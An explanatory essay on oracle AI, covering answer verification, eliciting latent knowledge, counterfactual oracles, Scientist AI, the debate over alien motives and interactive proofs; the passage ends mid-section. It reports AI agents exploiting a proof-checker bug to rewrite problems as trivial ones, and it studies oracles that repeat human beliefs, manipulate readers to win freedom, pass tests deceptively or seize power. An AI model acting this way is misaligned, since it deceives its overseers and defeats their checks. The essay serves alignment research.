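# AI as an oracle: whether machines can answer questions beyond human reach, and whether their thinking should resemble ours

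## What an oracle is, and what "human-like" and "alien" mean

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This standard definition comes from *Thinking inside the box*, a peer-reviewed article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. The three were worried about machines far more intelligent than people, with goals that might be flawed, and they saw confining such a machine to answering questions as one way to limit the damage. They concluded that an oracle was perhaps safer than an unrestricted system but still potentially dangerous.

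An oracle appeals because it could be useful as well as safe. People have many questions they cannot answer, such as those about disease and mathematics, and a machine that answered them truthfully would be worth having even if nobody feared the alternatives. Whether such a machine is possible, and whether people could use its answers, may depend on how closely its thinking resembles human thinking.

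### Oracles and systems that act

An oracle is usually contrasted with an agent, which pursues a goal by acting in the world, such as by running programs or sending money. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) names two capabilities that make an oracle "agentic". The first is steering itself towards a goal, which includes breaking the goal into parts, judging partial results and deciding when to stop. The second is access to an environment, such as a database or the web. Many deployed systems have both capabilities, and the person asking may not notice because they get a reply either way.

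The 2012 definition is simpler. It concerns only the channel through which a system affects the world, so a machine that plans for a week inside its own hardware and then prints one paragraph still counts as an oracle. It would not count if it edited even a single file on the way to its answer. The distinction between oracles and agents is still a little blurry. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, points out that a system that answers questions in a persistent world is itself an agent, whose actions are pieces of text. People act on that text, and many of the arguments about whether oracles are safe start from this fact.

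Oracles also differ in what people ask of them. LessWrong's entry lists three types: a predictor, which takes a body of data and gives probabilities for future data; a question-answerer, which gathers data to answer a specific question; and an advisor, which answers questions about what people ought to do. According to the entry, an advisor would need a full specification of human values, which nobody has. The most prominent current proposal is the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025). *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a model of the world that generates theories to explain data, coupled to a machine that answers questions. This design is closer to a predictor or question-answerer than to an advisor.

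### What a useful oracle needs

First, the system must have the answer. Theorists often take this for granted. For example, *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies a setting where superintelligent machines know the correct answer and the person asking does not, so the only difficulty is getting the answer out of them. But some answers are beyond any machine. Perfect play in chess would require an exhaustive search of a game tree too large even for very advanced computers, and Genewein and colleagues conclude that no superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, however well it plays in practice.

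People must also be able to tell that the answer is right. Right and wrong answers can look alike. People usually tell them apart by comparing the machine's work with an expert's, but this stops working above human level. They then need a checkable answer, which is one that a person or a weaker machine can verify even if they couldn't have found it themselves.

That is enough for some purposes, but for others people must understand why the answer is true, well enough to apply the reason to new cases. An engineer can build a bridge from a design that passes every load test. She needs to understand the reasons behind that design to build the next bridge over softer ground, or else she has to ask the oracle again.

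*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) coins the phrase "Check-but-never-Know" for checking without understanding. Its example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert commentators and turned out to be highly effective. The paper argues that people can confirm the machine's success in such cases but can only memorise its results as rules of thumb. The example supports this argument only loosely, because AlphaGo's win is good evidence that it played well overall but weak evidence that any one move was good. Researchers can also investigate whether Go players did only memorise AlphaGo's results.

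### Four ways of checking

How hard it is to tell a right answer from a wrong one depends on the question.

People can quickly check some answers that were hard to find. Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was a prime number. About a century later, Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides it. It took a great mathematician to find that factor, but a schoolchild can check it by multiplying 641 by 6,700,417, without having to trust Euler.

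Other answers, such as deep theorems, can't be confirmed at a glance and need a proof. A proof breaks the argument into steps, and a reader who could never have found it can still check each one. If the proof is too long for a person to check, a program can do it. Mathematicians write proofs in the programming language Lean so that a computer can verify every step. Genewein and colleagues mention several recent machine results in this form, including a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one and that the checker has no bugs. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents worked on hard conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automated proof checker let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread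 quickly through the group.

People can check some answers only by waiting. This is true of a forecast of next year's harvest, and of much of science. A machine may propose a new biological mechanism in seconds, but the experiment to confirm it is still limited by how fast living cells work. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) addresses a further problem with forecasts. Once somebody acts on a forecast, it becomes one of the causes of what it describes. Suppose a trusted oracle announces that a bank will fail. Depositors rush to withdraw, and the bank fails. Had the oracle announced that the bank would survive, it might have survived. Since either forecast could have come true, waiting can't reveal which one better described the bank's condition beforehand. The paper proposes that the oracle report a set of values instead of a single one. It proves that a suitable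 set always exists, and that the set shrinks to the ordinary single estimate when the announcement doesn't affect the outcome.

For some questions, nobody knows how to check an answer. Would the First World War have broken out if the assassin at Sarajevo had missed? An oracle could answer confidently and in detail, but no proof or experiment would settle whether it was right. Many questions people would ask an advisor are like this, because they depend on what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. More questions can become checkable, however. Researchers who study debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, hope it will help people check some answers they cannot check directly.

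### How the machines work

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, often many billions. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies and adds them, applies a simple rule and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. During training, a program measures how far the output was from the target, nudges every adjustable number in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should do. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the product as "grown more than designed".

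A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a network that stands for some feature of its input. The textbook example comes from Word2Vec, an early program that assigned each word a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a relation people express in words can also exist as geometry.

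A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of human writing. Human categories are among the most prominent regularities in that writing, so Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between a model's representations and human concepts. They leave open how far the overlap extends.

Reinforcement learning instead scores what the system tries and makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The score can come from people's ratings, in which case human taste shapes what the system learns. It can also come from the result of a game or from a proof checker, and then a strange method that succeeds scores as well as a familiar one. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's rule is to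 score the outcome and not the trace, so that training doesn't directly encourage the model to hide anything in it. The trace is not a full record of the computation, and he reports that models are becoming much smarter even when they write out no reasoning.

### Likeness and its opposites

"Human-like" can refer to a machine's concepts, its reasoning steps or its errors, and a machine can be human-like in one of these respects but not another. A chess program that searches millions of positions a second uses the same concepts of check and mate as its human opponent but reasons nothing like her. A student and a language model might get the same sum wrong through quite different reasoning steps.

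Writers use "alien" even more loosely. Pachocki put it in the title of his essay and warns towards the end of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". Pierucci and colleagues, who discuss his essay, distinguish four meanings of the word.

On their reading, Pachocki himself mostly uses the term for an unfamiliar combination of abilities. He holds that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence" because it is better than people at some things and worse at others. Each ability may be recognisable on its own.

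The word can also refer to goals. For this sense, Pierucci and colleagues cite Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who propose that training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects one of them, the assistant, whose traits people can describe in ordinary psychological terms. The rival hypothesis, called the Shoggoth view, is that the underlying network is itself an agent, with a psychology that may be inscrutable, and only plays the part of the assistant.

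Then there are ideas that people were unlikely to have but can follow once they see them. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for such ideas. The researchers broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks. One model scored whether a combination of blocks could plausibly belong in a single paper, and another scored whether any existing community of authors was in a position to propose it. "Alien" combinations are plausible ones with no such community nearby. Using only data from before 2025, the researchers selected less than 1% of the possible combinations and recovered ones that appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate of chance. For strictly novel combinations, the figure was 3.24 times chance, even with extra weight on how unavailable a combination was to existing communities. So the method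 can predict new directions to some extent, but much less than the larger figure suggests. Every building block came from a human paper, and a competent reader could understand all of the results.

In the strongest sense, "alien" describes a concept that people cannot form, a distinction that a machine uses but nobody can adequately translate into human concepts. A concept can be new without being alien in this sense. Mermaids are imaginary, but anyone who knows what a human and a fish are can understand one. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern inside a network that becomes active for a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that gets overturned" comes close to describing what these share, but the network might be tracking something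 more exact, for which people have no concept. Researchers could locate the pattern, strengthen or suppress it, and measure the effects without being able to state what it meant. The example is hypothetical, and whether any actual model has untranslatable concepts remains open.

What an oracle could usefully tell people depends mostly on whether it has ideas no person has thought of and whether its concepts can be translated into terms people understand. Uneven abilities don't make its answers harder to use. Strange goals affect whether it would report honestly, which is a separate concern.

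### The supposed tradeoff

Two tempting claims about machine thinking need separate evidence. The first is that a machine built to think like people will find only what people could have found. The second is that a machine built to think differently will find more but return answers nobody can use.

One claim is that resembling people limits what a system can find. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience, whereas today's language models learn mostly from human data. They extend the point to reasoning steps, writing in a passage quoted by VentureBeat that more efficient mechanisms of thought "surely exist" in non-human languages. The quoted words assert that such mechanisms exist but give no evidence for them.

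Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, makes a similar argument about concepts, which involves an "abstraction barrier". He suggests that systems which learn mainly from human cognitive products may stay inside existing human frameworks, however fast they run. The report supports this with a thought experiment in which a modern model gets as much text as it does now, but the content is restricted to science from before Newton. The report describes it as highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but people who had only those books and no new observations would probably have failed as well, so the failure may have more to do with a lack of data than with resembling people. But Artiles and colleagues found that their sampler, working entirely with human building blocks, produced a more varied set of ideas than leading language models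 did, at about the same quality or better. Some of the limit therefore seems to come from how a system searches rather than from the human origin of its materials.

The other claim is that a machine's answers are unusable if the machine is unlike people. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* defends an extreme form of this claim, that as predictive accuracy approaches the limit the environment allows, interpretability for a fixed observer "must strictly decrease". On this view, a powerful enough machine finds signal in detail that people can only treat as noise. But human observers aren't fixed, since they learn and build instruments. The paper also grants that people can check whether the machine succeeds, so even if the argument holds, they lose only understanding. Euler's factor would be just as good if nobody could follow the process that produced it. The claim is more plausible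 where people can check an answer only by following the reasoning behind it.

People face a tradeoff only if, for the same questions, human-like thinking limits what a machine can discover and alien answers are too hard to check. If human-likeness limits discovery but people can still check alien answers, the sensible course is to build the alien machine and check its answers. If human-likeness doesn't limit discovery, developers can keep their systems human-like, and it hardly matters whether people can use alien answers.

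## Arguments about whether an oracle would report the truth or what people would believe

An oracle might find the truth by methods very unlike human thinking and still give people the answer they would have reached without it. This can happen because people train the system by marking its answers right or wrong, so it learns to produce answers that they will mark right. Those are the true answers only as long as people can tell which answers are true.

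Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. Knowledge is latent when it affects what a system does but doesn't appear in its answers, and eliciting it means training the system to report it. They used only questions with plain answers, so that nobody could blame the difficulty on vague wording.

### A diamond in a vault

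Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. A camera watches the room, and a computer operates many sensors and moving parts in combinations too complicated for the owner to follow. The computer relies on a predictor, a neural network that takes in the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will record next. People rate predicted videos, a program learns to imitate their ratings, and the computer carries out the sequence of actions whose predicted video the program rates highest.

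The ratings depend on what the camera will show. Suppose one sequence lets in a thief, who takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video looks perfect. But the predictor could forecast that video only if its calculation represented the thief and his picture, so the machine contains the information that the diamond is gone. The owner would reject the sequence if she had that information. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want her safety to depend on an arms race with her own security system.

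So they add a reporter, an extra part of the network that takes the predictor's internal numbers and a question, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and gives an answer. To train it, people let a weak computer whose plans they can follow run the vault. They write down the right answers to questions about what happened, and a program adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The weak computer sometimes tampers with the camera too, but so clumsily that everybody notices. They hope the reporter will keep giving true answers when a stronger computer makes plans that nobody can follow.

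Two very different reporters would pass this training. To compare them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people have one for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

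The direct translator converts the machine's variables into the human ones. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and answers accordingly. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and its answer is what it predicts a person would conclude from them. When the thief leaves his picture of the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there, because anyone watching the video would think so.

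An oracle that reports the truth and one that reports what people would believe give the same answers about the weak computer's plans, because people's beliefs about those plans are true. Training only compares answers with labels, so it can't distinguish between the two oracles.

### What a few wrong labels do

That was the favourable case, in which people make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they label 10,000 training questions and get 300 wrong in a predictable way, perhaps by always mistaking a certain good replica for the diamond. The human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator correctly reports that the object is a replica, so it matches only 9,700. On the other 300 questions, training pushes the reporter away from the truth.

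Errors in the labels favour the simulator only if they are predictable, as they are when people share an illusion. If people had instead hit the wrong key 300 times at random, the simulator couldn't have predicted which labels would be wrong, and both reporters would have scored about 97%.

Christiano and colleagues think developers could deal with many such errors by penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, training a second system to point out how the labellers might have been fooled, and rechecking the few labels that influence the result unusually strongly. But the error rate would still have to be well below one in 10,000 for a reporter that needs 10,000 training examples, and around one in a billion for one that needs a billion.

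If people manage even this, both reporters score 100%, and the result depends on the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency towards one kind of solution when several fit the data equally well. Nothing in the labels makes the network favour the direct translator.

An oracle can therefore be too human-like in its errors, because the reporter goes wrong just where a person would. This can happen even if the predictor's concepts and reasoning steps are very unlike a person's and have led it to the truth, so making the machine think less like a person would not fix the problem. People would not notice the problem from the oracle's record either, because it would correctly answer every question they could check and repeat their own opinion only on the questions for which they needed an oracle.

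### Better labels

The obvious fix is to find cases where a person watching the video would be fooled but someone else knows the truth and can label them correctly. Christiano and colleagues used a game to look for ways to get such labels. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for a coherent story in which it fails. Any such story, however unlikely, is enough to rule out the method.

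In one version, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then writes the labels himself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and decides that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough observer, who looks for all hundred, gets it right. Training can therefore still produce a human simulator, which would miss any attack that depends on physics no human knows. For example, an attacker might use an unknown fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent.

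AI assistants could teach the operator that physics first. People would need some way to keep the assistants honest, such as debate between systems, and Christiano and colleagues grant that it works. They object that a system able to explain what the predictor knows might take far more computing power to train than the predictor itself. The predictor gained its knowledge through training that adjusted numbers, without anyone having to explain anything. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computing power to train than a system that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. If so, people could build the predictor before they could build a system to teach them what it knows, and the operator's labels would fall short of the predictor's knowledge.

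### Letting people learn what the data imply

Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) explains a proposal by Christiano for closing this gap. Usually, people train a network on questions they can answer and hope it generalizes sensibly to harder ones. In imitative generalization, a program searches for what the data imply, written in a form people can use. People then answer the harder questions themselves with the help of what it finds.

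Her example is a set of dog photographs, labelled by breed, in which every husky stands on snow. People want to sort a second set, in which some of the huskies stand on grass, and they don't know the breeds. An ordinary network may learn that a lot of white in the lower half of a picture means "husky", and it will then fail on grass. In the proposal, the program searches over written instructions, *z*, and gives each version a score:

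score(*z*) = log P(*z*) + the sum, over all labelled photographs, of log P(label | photograph, *z*)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions before they see any data. The second measures how well people who followed the instructions would have predicted the known labels. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white at the bottom" do equally well on the second term, because every husky in the labelled set is on snow. If people find the fluffy dog description a thousand times more plausible, its score is higher by log 1,000. Nobody could judge every candidate by hand, so networks trained on samples of human judgement do most of the scoring. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label the second set, and another network learns to imitate their labelling.

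The output is still a human answer, but from people who have in effect learnt from all the data the machine learnt from. If this worked, the human simulator would become worth having.

Barnes describes the scheme as a research proposal with serious open questions, the hardest of which is what form *z* should take. A text containing everything a network has learnt about images would be extremely long, and much of that knowledge may be impossible to put into words. She imagines a blind person trying to label the photographs from written instructions, working through each one pixel by pixel. The task would be easier if *z* were a network with notes on what its parts detect, because the labeller could then read that the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat were active. But the notes could be false. A snow detector with the note "husky detector" would fit the labelled photographs perfectly,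 and the only protection is that people might look at the wiring and find it implausible that snow alone would set off a husky detector.

Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which they call ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world. The best-scoring model of the vault might contain no variable for a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but would have no idea how to answer the question about the diamond. They would be like someone given the program that runs the universe and enough computing power to run it. Everything that happens would be somewhere in the program, but nothing would be labelled. Christiano and colleagues think that people given enough time might well find the right correspondence between the model's variables and their own concepts, and recognise it when they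 saw it. But they couldn't describe a way of finding it that would work for every model, and training a reporter to find it raises the problem of the human simulator again.

No one knows how often this would happen in practice. They don't much expect a clean mismatch, such as a machine that describes the world as vibrating strings where people speak of particles. They worry more about messy mismatches that can't be described briefly, and they point out that much of what went on inside the large language models of 2021 was unrecognisable to researchers.

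### Penalising the wrong reporter

Another approach is to keep the same labels but penalize the reporter for how it computes its answers. If a truthful reporter and a human simulator both match every label, even a small penalty on some feature found only in the human simulator would lead training to favor the truthful reporter.

Penalising complexity seems a good way to favour the translator over the simulator, because the translator needs only a dictionary from the machine's variables to the human ones, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues make the comparison exact with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from the changing counts they have learnt to recognise a few kinds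 of object, including one of size five that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, and the simulator has to store the rules by which people infer objects from counts. The translator is simpler only if the patterns take less space to write down than the rules.

A dictionary of a few small patterns is short, but it grows as the machine's concepts move away from the human ones, while the human rules stay the same size. If molecules, atoms and fields all lie between the predictor's variables and a question such as "How many people are in the room?", the translator may become more complicated than the human simulator. A complexity penalty would then select the simulator.

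On this argument, the more alien a machine's concepts are, the harder they are to translate, and the more likely the oracle is to just repeat human beliefs. Alien thinking can therefore be a cause of answers that are too human, although people often treat the two as opposite worries.

A penalty on computing time works somewhat better. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, whereas the simulator has to reason through the evidence again as a person would. The penalty fails if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues found this objection less damaging than their others, since somebody might find a set of questions hard enough that answering honestly takes less computation than simulating a person.

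They also considered penalizing a reporter for waiting to answer. The predictor works out the theft before it finishes the video, so a reporter that looks for the theft can answer sooner than one that needs the video. Their counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera so that nobody will ever find out, and only then decides whether to steal. Once he has tampered with the camera, a reporter can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it can't yet tell whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "safe" straight away therefore gets a smaller penalty than one that waits to find out the truth.

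People could instead compare answers across many cases. A human simulator would report tampering exactly when a person could see it, which might look suspicious. But a reporter could learn to pass this test too, by giving whatever set of answers looks consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, though they admit their argument is far from conclusive.

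All these counterexamples describe what could happen. They don't show that any real network would become a human simulator, nor could they, given the method of the game. The researchers insisted on the worst case because they feared that a technique that works on machines at human level might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Even so, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

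An early experiment gave some grounds for optimism about ordinary cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers at EleutherAI trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted probes, simple formulas that read an answer off the numbers inside the network. The probes usually gave the right answer even when the model's output was wrong, particularly in the middle layers, so the truth was still encoded in the network. But the researchers had taught the models these errors and already had the right answers. People using a machine to answer questions beyond their own knowledge would not have these advantages. Experiments in which weak supervisors train stronger models come closer to that situation.

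Even a complete solution would give people less than they want from an oracle. Christiano and colleagues ask only for true answers to questions that people already understand. They imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes influenza and who question a machine whose model of the world includes viruses. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party. If they caught influenza from one another, the machine should say that there was miasma, because something real lies behind the pattern people call miasma. If a terrorist poisoned them, it should say that there was none. The machine can give both answers without ever mentioning viruses. Such answers may be enough to guard a vault, and Christiano and colleagues argue that they may be enough to keep people safe from powerful AI, but they would not help anyone who wants to cure influenza.

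### Answers chosen for their effects

The reporter discussed so far has no aims of its own, and gives false answers only because they match the labels. A more capable system might choose its answers for their effects. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried in their 2012 article on oracles that a machine far better than people at persuasion could use its answers to influence its readers, perhaps enough that its keepers would give it more freedom.

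A reward for accuracy is enough to cause trouble, even without persuasion. Suppose again that a trusted oracle's forecast can start a run on a bank. If it announces a 2% risk of failure, depositors stay calm and the risk really is 2%, but if it announces a 99% risk, they panic and the risk really is 99%. Either forecast would be correct once the oracle had made it.

A common scoring rule penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the alarming one. A system that minimised its penalty and took account of its own influence would therefore announce the failure and ruin the bank. It would do so without giving a false answer or needing any ill will towards anybody.

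Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a random device hides one answer in a hundred. A computer stores the hidden answer, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came. When people do read an answer, the reward is the same whatever the answer contains, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. The oracle can't tell in advance which answers the device will hide, so its best policy is always to give the forecast that would be right if nobody saw it, which for the bank is 2%.

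The reward here depends on the outcome rather than a person's opinion, so it gives no advantage to a human simulator either, unless the record of the outcome can be wrong, as the vault's camera was. But a program must be able to score the hidden answer without anybody reading it. This is easy for tomorrow's share prices or a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but impossible for questions that only human judgement can settle, which include most of the advice people might want. The forecasts also describe a world in which nobody received them, so they can show how bad an epidemic will be if the authorities do nothing, but not how it will go once the authorities have read the forecast.

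Armstrong and O'Rorke also describe an oracle that is safer because its answers carry very little information. Choosing one of eight listed options conveys only three bits, which leaves little room for manipulation. But the person asking has to think of the eight options first, so the oracle can't tell her anything she hadn't considered.

How a system is rewarded in training doesn't determine what it will be like afterward. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the ideal oracle would be blind to the consequences of its answers, but that this blindness is unlikely to arise by default and nobody yet knows how to make it more likely. Counterfactual rewards help only to the extent that they produce this blindness. They also become less reliable when there are several oracles. Suppose two copies of one system get the same question and the device hides only one answer. The public reads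 the other answer, which is probably identical. The copy whose answer is hidden could then get a higher reward by giving an answer that makes the world easier to predict when the other copy gives it too.

### An oracle without aims

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prefer an oracle with no aims that a reward could corrupt. Their Scientist AI uses its theories about the data to calculate how probable an answer is, while tracking its uncertainty about those theories. Its training objective doesn't depend on its effects on the world.

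They want to train a Scientist AI to explain what people say and do instead of imitating it. If a thousand documents call a certain medicine safe, a system that imitates people learns to call it safe too. A Scientist AI would assign probabilities to different explanations for the documents, such as that the medicine is safe or that its manufacturer paid for all of them. In the same way, it would treat "people believe that the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is in the vault" as separate variables, so the owner could ask about the diamond itself.

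To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, the system could answer as if it didn't exist, or as if it had no effect on the rest of the world. This condition is part of the question, whereas Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle has to learn it from its rewards. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that another machine's proposed action does harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Unlike most oracles, a guardrail is useful even if nobody reads or understands its answers.

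Their boldest claim is that more computing power would make the system safer. They argue that its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. They cite evidence that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception with more training.

Separate variables for the diamond and for people's beliefs about it avoid the problem of the two reporters only if the machine's diamond variable means what people mean by "diamond". If the best theories describe the vault in terms unfamiliar to people, somebody still has to connect those terms to the word, and the evidence for the connection is again a set of human labels. Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be mostly interpretable, as the theories of human science are. Christiano and colleagues saw no guarantee that people could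 read the theory that predicts best. Neither side has a proof, and they disagree about whether the best description of the world is one that people can understand. The claim about a single best solution doesn't settle this, because a real system has limited computing power and only approximates that solution. The 2025 paper is a research plan, argued without equations, for a system that had not yet been built.

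### Whether alien motives lead to disaster

A system might acquire aims even if nobody meant it to have any. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that anything like current training will produce machines with a mix of strange motives that happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour during training. In their view, such a machine would most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligent one could get what it wanted, so everyone would die. If they are right, an oracle with these motives would give true answers only while doing so served those motives.

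The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, replied in 2025 that the conclusion doesn't follow. He finds it plausible that machines will have strange motives, but he is less certain of it than Yudkowsky and Soares are. They compare training with natural selection, which favored people who had more offspring but produced people who use contraception. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't turn it into a motive. Language models learn from human writing, which gives them concepts such as honesty and harm that training can work with.

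His main objection is to the inference that a machine with strange motives would be disastrous. If a machine's motives are alien, we should expect it to behave oddly in some situations outside its training. For disaster to follow, the odd behavior must occur in situations that matter and take the form of seizing power. Programs that classify images are alien in this sense. Researchers can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that a program labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, yet these programs do reasonably well on ordinary new photographs.

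Carlsmith traced the argument back to an older one, which held that any flaw in a machine's values is fatal because the machine will pursue them without limit. That is a good reason not to make a machine the absolute ruler of the world, but he pointed out that it is an equally good reason not to give a human that power. A machine that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as resisting shutdown, might be safe without having perfect values. He also thought it significant that, by late 2025, nobody had seen a model reason that its values were alien and that it should therefore take over. He argued that people who count a model's misbehaviour as evidence should also count the absence of such reasoning, though he added that the evidence might change within six months.

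He concedes that this doesn't settle the matter. A machine that searches its options very thoroughly is more likely to find the rare ones on which its values differ from human values. If a machine behaves well in order to pass its tests, the tests are worthless. And if it becomes much more capable just as it gets its first chance to do real damage, its earlier behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do. These are serious concessions, but they describe specific problems that researchers could try to measure or prevent, unlike the bare claim that machines are alien.

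Carlsmith's standard is the right one, but it is demanding for oracles because the inputs that matter most are questions whose answers people can't check. Nobody would notice if the oracle behaved oddly on those questions. People trust an image classifier because they can look at the image themselves. Researchers can check an oracle in a similar way only by choosing questions they know the answers to and keeping those answers out of its training. They can then see whether the oracle still reports the truth when the people who trained it would have got it wrong.

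## Proofs about how much a weak checker can learn from a stronger answerer

Withheld answers can test an oracle only on questions that somebody has already answered. Computer scientists have studied a more ambitious check, in which a weak party, the verifier, questions a strong one, the prover, about a claim the verifier could not settle alone. Their results are theorems, so they apply to a prover of any intelligence, including one that lies, provided the assumptions hold.

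### Finding and checking

Suppose an organiser needs a timetable for a conference with 200 talks. The number of possible timetables is enormous, and no known method finds a workable one quickly in every case. But if someone hands her a timetable, she can check in an afternoon whether any speaker has to be in two places at once.

Complexity theory is the study of how the number of steps needed to answer a question grows with the question's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A workable timetable is a certificate that one exists, and the factor 641 was Euler's certificate that Fermat's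 number was not prime. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most experts believe that NP also contains problems outside P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

People could use an oracle for NP problems without trusting it when the answer is "yes", because they could check the solution it gave. When the answer is "no", for example because no workable timetable exists, there is no solution to check. A list of every possible timetable and its clashes would be a proof, but it would be far too long to read, and nobody knows of a short certificate that works in general.

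### Questions the prover can't predict

A verifier can check more claims by choosing its questions at random. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and his friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can answer correctly every time. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

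Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff gave this kind of exchange a general definition in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, the prover has unlimited computing power, and the verifier has polynomial time and a source of random numbers. If the claim is true, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier with high probability. If it is false, no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing the verifier.

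Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found what is now called the sum-check protocol, a way to check enormous sums like this. For a small example, take g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, and do all the arithmetic modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The four values of g are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the total is 9. The prover claims this total, and the verifier wants to check it without adding up the terms.

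1. The prover leaves x open, adds up over y alone and sends the result, 5X + 2.
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9. The prover might have invented a formula with the right total, so the verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say X = 10. The formula gives 52, and the prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52.
3. The prover sends 10Y + 21. The verifier confirms that 21 + 31 = 52, picks Y = 4 at random and gets 61.
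4. The verifier works out g(10, 4) for itself. It is 40 + 20 + 1 = 61, so the verifier accepts.

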